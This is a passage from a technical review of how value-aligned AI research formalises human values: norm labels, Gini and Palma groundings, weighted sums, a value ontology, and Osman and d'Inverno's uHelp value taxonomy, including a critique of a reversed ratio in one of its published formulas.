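*Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) gives labels a formal definition. Its function *val* assigns each norm a non-empty set of values:

val: N → 2^V \ ∅

N is the set of norms, V is the set of values, and 2^V \ ∅ is the set of non-empty subsets of V. A city might label an income tax "equality" and a curfew "security". Society also ranks the values without ties, and a utility function uses that ranking to rank whole sets of norms.

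Labels are easy to assign, because they require no data or simulation, and they make explanations simple. However, they don't depend on what a norm does. If the city spent the tax revenue on subsidies for its richest residents, the tax would keep its "equality" label and the program would have no way to detect the mistake. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, criticise earlier research on choosing norms for taking each norm's support for a value as an input without further justification. Another problem is that the utility function always ranks a set of norms above any smaller set it contains, so adding a labelled norm raises the ranking even if nobody follows that norm.

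*On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) criticizes most research for treating values as abstract entities with little more than a preference order. It instead models how an action can serve some values and conflict with others, as Schwartz's theory predicts. If a value is only a label, someone has to notice each such conflict and record it.

### From Schwartz's goals to a threshold on the Gini index

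Montes and colleagues wanted values to be more than labels, so they began with Schwartz's statement that the main content of a value is the type of goal it expresses. Montes and Sierra give three reasons for building the formal model on these goals rather than on abstract values or the requirements of human life behind them. First, people can check whether a goal has been achieved, which they cannot do with an abstract value. Second, the requirements of life include survival, which does not concern software. Third, a designer who writes the goals keeps complete control over what each value means. They say that a goal *g* grounds the semantics of value *v* in context *C*.

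A goal in artificial intelligence is traditionally either true or false. Montes and colleagues consider this too coarse for values and propose fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. They express a value's importance as a satisfaction threshold, so an agent tries to achieve the goal well enough rather than as fully as possible.

Their example is equality of wealth, which they test with the Gini index. *Microscopic Models for Welfare Measures Addressing a Reduction of Economic Inequality* (2014) defines the index for incomes using the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on. With perfect equality, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini index is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the area under the diagonal. It is 0 under complete equality and 1 under maximal inequality.

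Montes and colleagues describe the goal in words. A simple formula that fits their description is:

satisfaction = 1 − Gini index; the agent acts if satisfaction < threshold

Suppose Ana cares deeply about equality and has a satisfaction threshold of 0.8, while Ben cares less and has a threshold of 0.4. If the Gini index is 0.36, satisfaction is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. This is below Ana's threshold but above Ben's, so Ana's software agent tries to reduce inequality and Ben's does nothing.

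A high threshold, though, may mean either that equality matters a lot to Ana or that she has a strict idea of what counts as equal. Thresholds for different goals are also hard to compare. A threshold of 0.8 for equality and 0.6 for privacy doesn't show that equality matters more, because the two scales measure different things. If Ana's agent cannot reach both thresholds, it needs another rule to decide which goal to sacrifice.

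### Lewin's objection to treating values as goals

Lewin's distinction between values and goals directly challenges this approach. In *Field Theory In Social Science*, Lewin describes a goal as a field of forces that all point towards one region. A value instead determines which activities attract or repel a person in a given situation, so it "induces" force fields but is not itself one.

Montes and colleagues avoid the crudest version of the problem because their goals persist. Ana's agent keeps its goal after reaching 0.8 and acts again if inequality rises. Montes and colleagues also treat a goal only as a proxy for the value in one context. This resembles Lewin's theory, in which one value can produce different goals in different situations.

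In Lewin's account, a person's values produce new goals, but in this approach the designer writes the goals in advance. Montes and Sierra state that their agents do not learn to interpret a value in each context. An agent with a goal about wealth therefore has no concept of equality that it could apply to a hospital waiting list.

The threshold also can't guide the agent's choice between policies that both exceed it. Suppose Ben's agent can choose between policies with satisfactions of 0.5 and 0.9. Both exceed 0.4, so equality gives the agent no reason to prefer either. Someone guided by fairness in Lewin's sense would still find the second policy more attractive. Lewin's objection therefore applies to the threshold more than to the idea of a persistent goal. Current psychology doesn't separate goals from guiding principles as sharply as he did. In *Psychology and Value*, Steinert (2023)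 describes values, in the sense most psychologists study, as both broad motivational goals and guiding principles.

### Functions that score the world

Engineers can keep the degrees and drop the threshold. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. They define a value as a graded preference between two states:

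Prf(s, s′) ∈ [−1, 1]

The number represents one agent's preference between states s and s′ with respect to one value. It is positive if the agent prefers s′, negative if the agent prefers s, and 0 if the agent is indifferent. Only properties relevant to the value should influence the number. For gender equality, equal salaries and equal parental leave are relevant, but whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 is not. Sierra and colleagues leave open how to calculate the degree to which a state has these properties and how to turn that degree into a preference.

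A simpler function gives each state its own score. This rules out circular preferences, which the pairwise definition allows, such as preferring B to A, C to B and A to C. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) uses such a function to measure equity in sharing water among four villages. The score is 1 minus the Gini index of the number of litres available to each person.

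The equity score depends on whether the function compares villages or people. Suppose one village has 90 people with 20 litres each and another has 10 people with 40 litres each. The Gini index is 0.17 across the two villages but only 0.08 across the 100 people, so the equity score is 0.83 by village and 0.92 by person. The function also ignores the total amount of water, so equity would be 1 even if everyone had only one litre.

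The choice of formula can reverse a comparison. Suppose two societies each have ten people and a total income of 100. The Palma ratio divides the total income of the richest 10% by that of the poorest 40%, so a lower ratio means more equality.

| | Incomes | Gini index | Palma ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15, 15, 30 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| Society B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 35 | 0.33 | 1.75 |

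With incomes sorted from lowest to highest, the Gini index is:

Gini = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × total income) − (n + 1) / n

The sum in brackets is 730 for society A and 715 for society B. The Gini index is therefore 1,460/1,000 − 1.1 = 0.36 for A and 1,430/1,000 − 1.1 = 0.33 for B. The Palma ratio is 30/20 = 1.5 for A and 35/20 = 1.75 for B. Society B is more equal than A by the Gini index but less equal by the Palma ratio.

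The Gini index and the Palma ratio disagree because the Palma ratio ignores how the five people in the middle divide their income. In society B these five people have equal incomes, which lowers the Gini index. The richest person also earns more in B than in A while the poorest four earn the same as in A, which raises the Palma ratio. The Lorenz curves cross because the poorest 80% have 55 in A and 56 in B, but the poorest 90% have 70 in A and 65 in B.

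The choice of formula affects what a system does. An agent that requires 1 − Gini to be at least 0.65 would intervene in society A and leave B alone, while one that requires a Palma ratio of at most 1.6 would do the reverse. Both designers could truthfully claim to have implemented equality. Testing the code wouldn't reveal the disagreement, because neither formula contains a mistake. Someone has to decide whether equality in this context is mainly about the gap between the extremes or about the whole distribution.

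### Rankings, groundings and value systems

People often find it easier to compare two options than to give each a number. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) therefore base their definitions on rankings. They start with a set of *entities* E, which can be options, such as train routes, or outcomes, such as the effects of a government policy. Their definitions build on one another:

- The *alignment* of the entities with a value is a weak order, a ranking that covers every pair, allows ties and is consistent along a chain. The expression e ≼ᵢ e′ means that e′ is at least as aligned with value i as e is.
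- An *alignment function* Aᵢ represents this ranking with numbers, so that e ≼ᵢ e′ exactly when Aᵢ(e) ≤ Aᵢ(e′).
- A *grounding* is a set of weak orders, one for each value. The corresponding *grounding function* lists the alignment functions: (A₁, …, Aₘ).
- The *value system* of an agent is another weak order over the same entities, derived from the grounding. It ranks them with all the agent's values taken together.

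The Gini index and the Palma ratio are different groundings of equality, because one ranks society B highest and the other ranks society A highest.

To represent a whole value system with numbers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a weighted sum:

A(e) = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

This is the calculation from the shower-head example, with positive weights that add up to 1.

A weak order ranks every pair of options, but people may be unable to compare some pairs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may be incomplete because some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that people have no common scale for comparing them. Their data nevertheless allow only three answers to a comparison: more, less or equal. "Equal" doesn't cover the case where someone can't compare the options. If two jobs are exactly equal to someone, an extra €10 a month for one should make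 it the better job. Someone who can't compare a job that offers freedom with one that offers security may still be unable to choose after one of them pays €10 more.

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) lets people rank their values by importance while leaving some pairs unranked. It suggests converting this partial ranking into numbers when an application needs them. The numbers make calculation easier, but they add comparisons that people didn't make.

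### What a weighted sum assumes

A weighted sum lets a gain in one value make up for a loss in another, always at the same rate. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two car routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency, which measures time, and −2.0 on sustainability, which measures fuel. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver for whom efficiency counts twice as much gets these totals:

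city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The motorway wins even though it is worse on the driver's more important value, because its fuel saving outweighs the lost time. A program that compared efficiency first and used sustainability only to break ties would choose the city route. This strict ordering suits someone who would never give up any safety for convenience, and a weighted sum generally cannot represent that person's preferences.

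The result also depends on units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn. Suppose an engineer converts the times from hours to half-hours without adjusting the weights. The efficiency scores double, the totals become −9.2 and −9.6, and the city route ranks first. "Twice as important" therefore has no fixed meaning until somebody specifies the scales. Rankings for each value don't determine the scales, because many sets of numbers represent the same ranking and can give different weighted sums.

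Some reasonable value systems cannot be represented by a weighted sum. Suppose three hospital schedules score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on efficiency and fairness. For any weights that sum to 1, the compromise gets 0.45 and at least one of the extreme schedules gets 0.5 or more. A manager who chooses the compromise can still have a consistent ranking, such as one that judges each schedule by its lower score. This ranking meets the general definition of a value system but not the weighted-sum version that the program uses.

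Another option is to multiply values instead of adding them in a weighted sum. *The AI Economist* (2020), which uses AI to design tax policies, multiplies equality (1 minus a normalised Gini index) by productivity (the total wealth of all agents). An economy with no equality scores zero however rich it is, whereas in a weighted sum enough wealth could make up for the inequality. But multiplication still allows trade-offs, because doubling total wealth compensates for halving equality.

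Averages do have a practical advantage when a system combines several people's values. Sierra and colleagues point out that if the system takes simple averages both across values and across people, the order of the two steps doesn't affect the result. Suppose Ana rates a change at 0.8 for security and −0.4 for privacy, while Ben's ratings are −0.4 and 0.8. Simple averages give 0.2 in either order. But if the system takes each person's lower rating as their overall rating, both get −0.4, and so does the group average. If it instead averages the two people's ratings for each value first and then takes the lower result, the group gets 0.2. The order of the steps then decides whether the group accepts the change.

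### Does scoring outcomes build in consequentialism?

Critics can object that designing a program to score states of the world already assumes consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its outcomes. In deontological theories, some actions are right or wrong in themselves. If a doctor could get a patient to the same state of health by lying or by telling the truth, a function that scores only the patient's health must give both options the same score.

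Much of the field accepts being described as consequentialist. Sierra and colleagues list a consequentialist view of values among their assumptions, and add in a footnote that it eventually requires commensurable values. Montes and colleagues write that a norm is moral only to the extent that its effects agree with people's values. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) specifies a more detailed version, which is satisficing (a good enough outcome will do), pluralistic (it recognises several values), act-based (it judges individual actions) and preferential (it relies on the agent's preferences).

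Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) also call their model fundamentally consequentialist. They hypothesise that it may represent the results of human deliberation precisely enough, which they still plan to test in real-world settings, but they do not claim that people make moral judgements this way. Schwartz's theory does not require a consequentialist model, since, as Montes and colleagues note, it allows values to serve as standards for actions as well as outcomes.

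Osman and d'Inverno reply that their model isn't limited to outcomes, because the properties that define a value can also apply to an action itself, as in "lying is never acceptable". They note that engineers can write such properties in deontic logic or another formal language, but their own examples use only simple propositions.

The reply shows that a value's definition can include actions, but a later weighted sum can still let other values outweigh a prohibition. Suppose lying scores 0 on honesty and 1 on beneficence, while telling the truth scores 1 and 0.2. With weights of 0.4 for honesty and 0.6 for beneficence, lying gets 0.60 and telling the truth gets 0.52. The program recommends the lie even though it correctly scored it as dishonest. To rule out lying entirely, engineers have to remove lies from the options before scoring the rest. They then need another rule for cases in which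 every option breaks a prohibition.

A function that counts lies would also rank telling one lie above letting five other people lie, whereas someone who believes that lying is wrong in itself would usually refuse to tell it. Whether a system is consequentialist therefore depends on how it combines and uses the scores, as well as on what it measures.

### An ontology for the competing definitions

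Because values are written in so many forms, researchers can mean different things by "value", "norm" and "alignment". *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2024) tries to provide a common vocabulary. In computer science, an ontology is a machine-readable description of concepts and the relations between them. This one has five main concepts: agents, values, norms, outcomes and statements. It uses OWL, a standard web language for ontologies, with additional logical rules. Schwartz's values come from ValueNet, an existing ontology, and most of the 1,575 logical statements in the core come from DOLCE, a general-purpose ontology.

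In this design, alignment is a statement an agent makes about an outcome or norm, in a context and on the basis of certain properties. In the income example, one agent could rank society B higher because of its Gini index, while another could rank A higher because of its Palma ratio. Both statements could refer to equality, and the database could store both without a single ranking being selected.

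The researchers tested the vocabulary by encoding three earlier proposals:

- Montes and Sierra's method scores the outcomes that norms produce, a consequentialist approach.
- Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomies take no side between consequentialism and deontology.
- A 2018 method by Serramia and colleagues gives each norm a rate at which it promotes or demotes a value, in effect a label with a number. The ontology paper calls this deontological.

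The third method is only loosely "deontological", because a rate fixed in advance can still summarise what someone expects the norm to achieve. For instance, in the 2017 paper on norm-based regulations, a norm supports a value when it is meant to accomplish a goal that promotes the value.

The encoding succeeded without logical contradictions. The number of logical statements needed per concept fell from 100 in the first case to about 52 in the second and 25 in the third, which the researchers present as a sign of increasing conciseness. The comparison is weak evidence, because most of the statements in the first case covered technical details of a worked example.

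The ontology can describe the formulas, but OWL and its rules could not calculate some of the numerical results, such as a norm's alignment estimated from simulations or the combined importance of several values. OWL also treats a missing fact as unknown instead of false, so the program could not infer that a set of norms was free of conflicts just because nobody had recorded one. According to the project's page, *VAE ontology*, only parts of the same three proposals have been implemented so far. In 2024 the researchers had yet to test whether systems built on different definitions could exchange information through the ontology.

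## Building a value taxonomy: a worked example

Osman and d'Inverno use a *value taxonomy* to connect labels that people can easily discuss, such as fairness, to conditions that a program can check. The taxonomy is a graph that starts with a general value and moves through more specific concepts to those conditions. Their example is uHelp, a mobile app developed at Osman's institute in Barcelona. People use it to find help within their social network, such as someone to cover for them at work or lend them chairs for a party.

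### Two communities, two meanings of fairness

Potential users of uHelp brought up fairness in design meetings. Members of a Barcelona association of single-parent families understood it as balanced give and take, and didn't want members who constantly asked for help and never offered any. The team later discussed the app with a community that supports older people. This idea of fairness didn't fit there because the older members needed to be able to ask for help without volunteering. Fairness there meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

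The taxonomy for fairness has room for both meanings:

- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
    - Balanced give and take
      - *p₁*: a member's requests are in proportion to their offers of help
      - *p₂*: a member's requests are in proportion to the number of times others chose them to help
  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - *p₃*: volunteers have equal numbers of tasks
    - Fitting reward

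The named concepts are *label nodes*, and *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃* are *property nodes*. Osman and d'Inverno imagine designers starting with *p₂*, then noticing that it stops people who volunteer but are never picked from asking for help. The designers add *p₁* to fix this. Fitting reward, the idea that demanding tasks should count for more, has no property node yet.

Formally, a value taxonomy is a triple:

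V = (N, E, I)

N is the set of nodes and E is the set of edges, each running from a more general concept to a more specific one. The function I assigns each node an importance or leaves its importance undefined. The graph has no cycles, so no concept can be more general than itself. A node can have several parents. For example, equal treatment can be a specific form of both social justice and equality.

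For simplicity, Osman and d'Inverno do not allow property nodes to have children. Otherwise, a program would have to check that each parent property covered its children, and designers would have to decide whether a property's depth in the graph should affect its weight.

Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a program needs only the property nodes to judge behaviour, but they keep the labels so that people can deliberate. The community supporting older people, for example, could reject balanced give and take as a definition of fairness, still agree that fairness matters, and discuss what else it could mean. However, stakeholders agree on the labels while engineers write the properties, so stakeholders may have little chance to check the step that turns their value into a computation.

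### Why importance has to be an average

In the uHelp example, importance runs from −1 (opposition) through 0 (indifference) to 1 (utmost importance). Stakeholders can rank values instead of giving them numbers. Three doctors at Hospital del Mar, for example, put justice first, followed by non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence.

Osman and d'Inverno call a taxonomy *coherent* if the importance of every parent node is an aggregate of the importance of its children. They want the aggregation to meet three conditions:

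- **Symmetry:** the order of the children makes no difference.
- **Idempotence:** if all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too.
- **Monotonicity:** raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

Suppose a node has children with importances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If all three were 0.2, idempotence would make the parent 0.2. By monotonicity, raising two of them to their actual levels cannot lower the parent, so the parent is at least 0.2. The same argument, starting with all three at 0.8, shows that the parent is at most 0.8. The parent's importance therefore always lies between those of its least and most important children. When the aggregation is also symmetric, mathematicians call it an averaging operator.

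The mean, median, minimum and maximum all meet the three conditions, but they can give different results. For children of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the mean is 0.4 and the median is 0.2. Osman and d'Inverno use the mean in their example and leave other designers free to choose. Symmetry rules out fixed weights, so a designer cannot make reciprocity count twice as much towards fairness as fair treatment.

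With the mean, describing a value in more detail can make it less important. If reciprocity is the only child of fairness and has an importance of 0.8, fairness also gets 0.8. Adding fair treatment as a second child at 0.4 reduces fairness to 0.6, even if nobody cares any less about it. A community might consider fairness vital but each specific version of it only moderately important. The coherence rule doesn't allow that combination under any averaging operator.

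### Filling in the missing numbers

Stakeholders rarely rate every node, so Osman and d'Inverno provide an algorithm that calculates the rest. It goes through the graph repeatedly until it can add no more numbers, using these rules:

- If a parent has a rating and one child doesn't, the child gets the number that makes the mean correct.
- If several children lack ratings and nothing below them has one, they share the remaining amount equally.
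- If a parent has no rating but all its children do, it gets their mean.
- If only some children have ratings and nothing below the others has one, the parent and the unrated children all get the mean of the rated ones.
- If a parent and all its children have ratings that don't fit together, the program reports an error and stops.

In the remaining cases, the algorithm waits for more information. Suppose a community rates only two nodes, fairness at 0.7 and reciprocity at 0.6. The algorithm fills in the other nodes as follows.

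| Node | Importance | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.7 | The community |
| Reciprocity | 0.6 | The community |
| Fair treatment | 0.8 | 2 × 0.7 − 0.6 |
| Balanced give and take, *p₁*, *p₂* | 0.6 each | Reciprocity |
| Balanced division of labour, *p₃*, fitting reward | 0.8 each | Fair treatment |

Nobody in this community has expressed an opinion on fitting reward, but it now has an importance of 0.8. In their diagrams, Osman and d'Inverno underline the numbers that people supplied, and a working system would also need to distinguish those numbers from the rest.

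The algorithm can also produce numbers outside the scale. If the community rates fairness at 0.9 and reciprocity at 0.2, fair treatment gets 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6, above the maximum of 1. The published pseudocode doesn't check for this. Nodes with two parents can cause a different problem. If equal treatment is the only child of both social justice, rated 0.8, and equality, rated 0.2, no number for equal treatment satisfies the coherence rule. In both cases, someone has to consult the stakeholders again.

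### Adapting the taxonomy to a context

A *context-based taxonomy* keeps the nodes and edges of the general one but gives them new importances, independent of the old ones. Designers describe a context by a list of properties, and the program is in that context when all of them hold. For the community supporting older people, Osman and d'Inverno set *p₁* and *p₂* to 0 and *p₃* to 0.9. In their example, the single parents then look at the enlarged taxonomy and adopt the idea of fairness that the other community developed, spreading tasks evenly, alongside their own. They choose 0.8 for *p₁*, 0 for *p₂* and 0.7 for *p₃*.

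To keep large graphs readable, a further algorithm hides branches that lead only to properties of zero importance. Osman and d'Inverno describe this as an optional aid to visualisation. For the single parents, however, it changes the numbers higher up:

| Node | *p₂* kept in the graph | *p₂* removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fair treatment | 0.70 | 0.70 |
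| Fairness | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Reciprocity ranks below fair treatment in one column and above it in the other. The preprint's algorithm calculates importance over the full graph before hiding anything, which gives the first column. In the version for AAMAS 2024, a conference on multiagent systems, Osman and d'Inverno write that the upper nodes inherit the importance of the property nodes, which fits the second. The problem is that zero can mean either that people are indifferent to a property or that the property doesn't belong in this context.

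Designers can also choose a different rule for which properties to hide. One suggestion is to split the properties into two groups by importance, using k-means clustering, a method that groups numbers close in value, and hide the less important group. This would hide properties even if they were nearly as important as the rest. With importances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, at least one property would be hidden.

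### Calculating the degree of alignment

The degree of alignment combines how far behaviour satisfies each property with how important the property is. Osman and d'Inverno allow different ways of combining them and use this one:

A(e, V_c) = [I_c(p₁) × sd(e, p₁) + … + I_c(pₙ) × sd(e, pₙ)] / n

Here *e* is the entity the program evaluates, such as a person or a community. V_c is the taxonomy for context *c*, sd(e, p) is the degree to which *e* satisfies property *p*, and *n* is the number of property nodes.

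In their example, a mutual-aid community has incentives for volunteering and norms that spread tasks evenly. The incentives work moderately well, so *p₁* has a satisfaction of 0.5, while *p₃* has 0.9. The importances are 1 for *p₁* and 0.5 for *p₃*, replacing the single parents' earlier 0.8 and 0.7. The result is:

A = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.95 / 2 = 0.475

This score is better than it looks on a scale that ends at 1, because the community could get at most (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, even if it satisfied both properties completely. A system that intervened whenever alignment fell below 0.8 would therefore always intervene, however fairly the members behaved.

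The result also depends on leaving out *p₂*. By definition, a context-based taxonomy keeps all the nodes of the general one, so the single parents' taxonomy still contains *p₂* with an importance of zero. Counting it gives:

A = (0.5 + 0.45 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.317

The score falls by a third because of a property that the community regards as irrelevant. The published 0.475 is correct only if the program has removed *p₂*, and Osman and d'Inverno call removing it optional.

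They describe the formula as a weighted average, but a weighted average normally divides by the total weight. Doing so here would give 0.95 / 1.5 ≈ 0.633, with a maximum of 1, and *p₂* would have no effect. If some importances were negative, engineers could divide by the sum of all the importances' absolute values, so that 1 and −1 didn't cancel out.

The original formula has the advantage of reflecting how much importance a community gives its properties. A community that gives its only property an importance of 0.1 can score at most 0.1, whereas a true weighted average could give it 1. The divisor makes no difference when a program compares two policies for one community using the same taxonomy, but it matters when someone compares communities, adds a property or sets a minimum score.

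The formula has a more serious problem when it uses importances from the propagation algorithm. In the table of calculated importances above, the community rated reciprocity at 0.6, and the algorithm gave fair treatment 0.8. But reciprocity has two properties at 0.6 each, which can contribute up to 1.2 to the sum, while fair treatment has only one, which can contribute up to 0.8. The less important concept therefore has more influence on the score. This happens because the coherence rule copies a parent's importance to each child instead of dividing it among them, so a concept gains influence whenever an engineer adds another property below it.

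Fitting reward has the opposite problem. It has an importance of 0.8 but no property, so it contributes nothing to the score. A community could overload the volunteers who do the hardest tasks and still get the maximum score.

Osman and d'Inverno also suggest multiplying each property's contribution by the number of paths that lead to it. A property below equal treatment would count twice, once through social justice and once through equality. The score could therefore exceed 1, and a designer could change it by adding an edge to the graph.

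### The reversed ratio

The 0.475 example assumes its degrees of satisfaction. To calculate them from data, the program needs a formula for each property, and the published formula for balanced give and take is the wrong way round. In words, the 2024 preprint describes fairness for a mutual-aid community as "one does not ask for help more than what they volunteer". Its formula for *p₁* is:

number of requests / number of offers > 1

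A member who has made 10 requests and 2 offers has a ratio of 10 / 2 = 5, so she meets the condition even though she has asked for help five times as often as she has offered it. A member with 2 requests and 10 offers has a ratio of 0.2 and fails it.

The formula for the degree of satisfaction has the same mistake. With R as the ratio of requests to offers, it is:

sd = (R − 1) / (max R − 1) if R > 1, and R − 1 otherwise

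Designers must choose the maximum, max R. If it is 10, the member with 10 requests and 2 offers gets (5 − 1) / (10 − 1) ≈ 0.44. To correct the formula, designers should define R as offers divided by requests and set the condition to R ≥ 1, so that equal numbers are acceptable. The member's ratio is then 2 / 10 = 0.2 and her satisfaction is −0.8.

| Requests | Offers | Satisfaction as published | Satisfaction with the corrected ratio |
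|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.44 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | −0.80 | 0.44 |

The formula for *p₂* repeats the error by also putting requests in the numerator, and Osman and d'Inverno explain that a larger ratio means higher satisfaction. Yet their definition of a value taxonomy uses the correct condition, more offers of help than requests, as an example. Their AAMAS 2024 version and the copy they posted in February 2026 have the same formulas and explanation.

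The mistake isn't visible in the worked example because the example assumes a satisfaction of 0.5 for *p₁* instead of calculating it. With a maximum of 10, the published formula gives 0.5 when R is 5.5. Members of the community with incentives for volunteering would then make 5.5 requests for every offer. Osman and d'Inverno present these properties as simple illustrations, so the uHelp app may not contain the mistake.

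The corrected ratio still measures generosity more than balance, because the member with 10 offers and 2 requests scores higher than the one with 5 of each. Dividing the smaller number by the larger would measure balance, giving 0.2, 1 and 0.2 for the three members. The single parents mainly objected to greed, so they might prefer the corrected ratio, but an engineer would have to ask them. The engineer would also need a rule for members who have never made a request, because the corrected ratio would divide by zero.

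The result also depends on whether the program applies the ratio to each member or to the whole community. Together, the members in the first and last rows have made 12 requests and 12 offers, a perfect balance, although one of them made most of the requests. The 0.475 example applies to a whole community, where members' imbalances could easily cancel out in the same way.

The formula for *p₃* points in the right direction but depends heavily on a threshold. It compares the actual distribution of tasks with an equal one and accepts any difference Δ below a limit ε:

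sd = 1 − Δ / ε if Δ < ε, and −(Δ − ε) / (max Δ − ε) otherwise

Suppose four volunteers have 6, 2, 2 and 2 tasks. Their shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, compared with 1/4 each in an equal division. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, one measure that Osman and d'Inverno suggest, gives a difference of about 0.144 between the two distributions. With a limit of 0.2, satisfaction is 0.28, so the community counts as fair. With a limit of 0.1, satisfaction is about −0.03, so the community counts as slightly unfair. The formula uses only the number of tasks, so an afternoon of driving counts the same as lending a chair.

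The coherence rule and the propagation algorithm could not reveal any of these problems because they deal only with importance. The reversed ratio would show up within minutes if someone calculated the score for a few invented members and asked users whether the results looked right.

### Comparing the model with Rohan and Schwartz

After building the model, Osman and d'Inverno compare it with Rohan's review and Schwartz's theory, and conclude that it is consistent with the psychology. Their conclusion is fair for much of the model.

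| Idea in the psychology | How the taxonomy represents it | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Values concern desirable end states or behaviour | Property nodes | Good |
| Values guide the evaluation of behaviour | Degree of alignment | Good |
| People order values by importance | A number for each node | Good, though the numbers add detail |
| Personal, social and cultural value systems differ | Separate taxonomies for a person, a person's beliefs about others, and a group | Good |
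| Values hold across situations | Importances and nodes change with context | Poor |
| Some values conflict by nature | Nothing | Missing |

The separate taxonomies are a strength because they could hold all five records that the mediation program for two neighbours might need. The model leaves open how to merge several people's taxonomies into one for the group.

Osman and d'Inverno also cite Schwartz to support the coherence rule, because he calculates the importance of a value by averaging people's ratings of several items. But he averages them to reduce noise, since each item is an imperfect measure of the same priority. If he replaced one good item with another, the score should stay about the same. In a taxonomy, the children determine the parent's importance by definition, so replacing a child can change it.

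A means of achieving a value also differs from a more specific kind of that value, but the edges of the graph don't distinguish between the two. In an example from Rohan, someone who gives power a high priority may see a new car as necessary for staying socially superior. Osman and d'Inverno would represent owning the car as a property node below power, although it is a means of gaining status, not a more specific kind of power. They add that if the car is very important and no other property is involved, power must be very important too. But the person may want the car to get to work.

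The taxonomy conflicts with Schwartz's theory mainly over context. Schwartz's values hold across situations, whereas in the taxonomy a new context can add nodes and change how important they are. Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge this difference and side with value sensitive design, where van de Poel describes how values emerge, gain or lose importance, and change in meaning.

Part of this conflict is only apparent. Both uHelp communities care about fairness but differ over what it requires, so the general value carries over from one situation to another, which is consistent with Schwartz's theory. The theory is harder to reconcile with the rule that a value's importance in a context is independent of its general importance. Under that rule, a person's taxonomy could give fairness an importance of 0.9 in general, 0.1 at work and 0.8 at home, which contradicts the theory's claim that a person's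 basic priorities are the same everywhere.

Osman and d'Inverno reply by quoting Schwartz's statement that values influence action when they are "relevant in the context" and important to the actor. They take this to support letting importance vary. However, Schwartz names two separate conditions, which the taxonomy combines in one number. A volunteer might care a great deal about reciprocity but not expect it from an 85-year-old. The taxonomy would record 0 for *p₁*, just as it would for someone who doesn't care about reciprocity. Storing relevance separately would let the program keep her general priorities and apply them again when she asks a neighbour for a favour.

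### Can the graph represent opposing values?

In Schwartz's circle, values on opposite sides have conflicting motives, such as achievement and benevolence. An edge in a value taxonomy can only mean that one concept is more general than another. The graph can therefore group benevolence and universalism under self-transcendence, as Osman and d'Inverno show, but it cannot represent the opposition between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. Negative importance doesn't help, because it means that a person opposes a value, and someone can value both achievement and benevolence highly and still find that pursuing one gets in the way of the other.

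A hierarchy can, however, preserve more of the circle than it first appears to. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for recognising values in news, uses a hierarchy of 54 values in 20 categories and four broader domains. The top level has two dimensions, one for personal or social focus and one for growth or self-protection. Schwartz's theory places the four domains on these dimensions as follows.

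| | Growth | Self-protection |
|---|---|---|
| Personal focus | Openness to change | Self-enhancement |
| Social focus | Self-transcendence | Conservation |

Each domain belongs to one row and one column, so a value taxonomy can give it both as parents. Neighbouring domains then share a parent. Openness to change and conservation share none, and neither do self-enhancement and self-transcendence. These are the two oppositions in Schwartz's theory, and a program could recover them with the rule that domains without a common parent conflict.

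That rule would work only for this carefully built graph. In most taxonomies, two concepts without a common parent are just unrelated. For example, doctors at Hospital del Mar added pain control and cost efficiency to their four principles, and these two could have separate taxonomies without being opposites. Engineers would do better to add a second kind of edge that means "tends to conflict with" and use it to warn people about likely trade-offs. They shouldn't use it to forbid high ratings for both values, since some people hold opposing values strongly.

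Such edges would be useful within a single value too. Suppose three uHelp members make 5, 3 and 1 requests, and the community fulfils all nine by giving each member three tasks. The division of labour is equal, so *p₃* is fully satisfied. But the first member has asked for help five times and given it three times, so she fails the corrected version of *p₂*. To satisfy it, she would have to do more tasks than the others, which would violate *p₃*. Both properties are reasonable tests of fairness, but the taxonomy doesn't show that a community whose members need different amounts of help cannot fully satisfy both.

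## Learning what values mean and how much they matter

To avoid mistakes like the reversed ratio in the uHelp formulas, many researchers have a program learn groundings and weights from people's answers, choices or behaviour. The program can still go wrong, for instance if its designers ask the wrong question or assume too much about why people chose as they did.

### Three tasks and the data they need

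Learning a person's values involves three tasks, each of which needs different data.

| Task | Question | Typical data |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the values | Which values matter here? | Interviews, surveys, people's written reasons |
| Learn a grounding | Which option serves this one value better? | Comparisons or ratings of options on a single value |
| Estimate the weights | How much does each value count for this person? | Overall choices or observed behaviour, sometimes with reasons |

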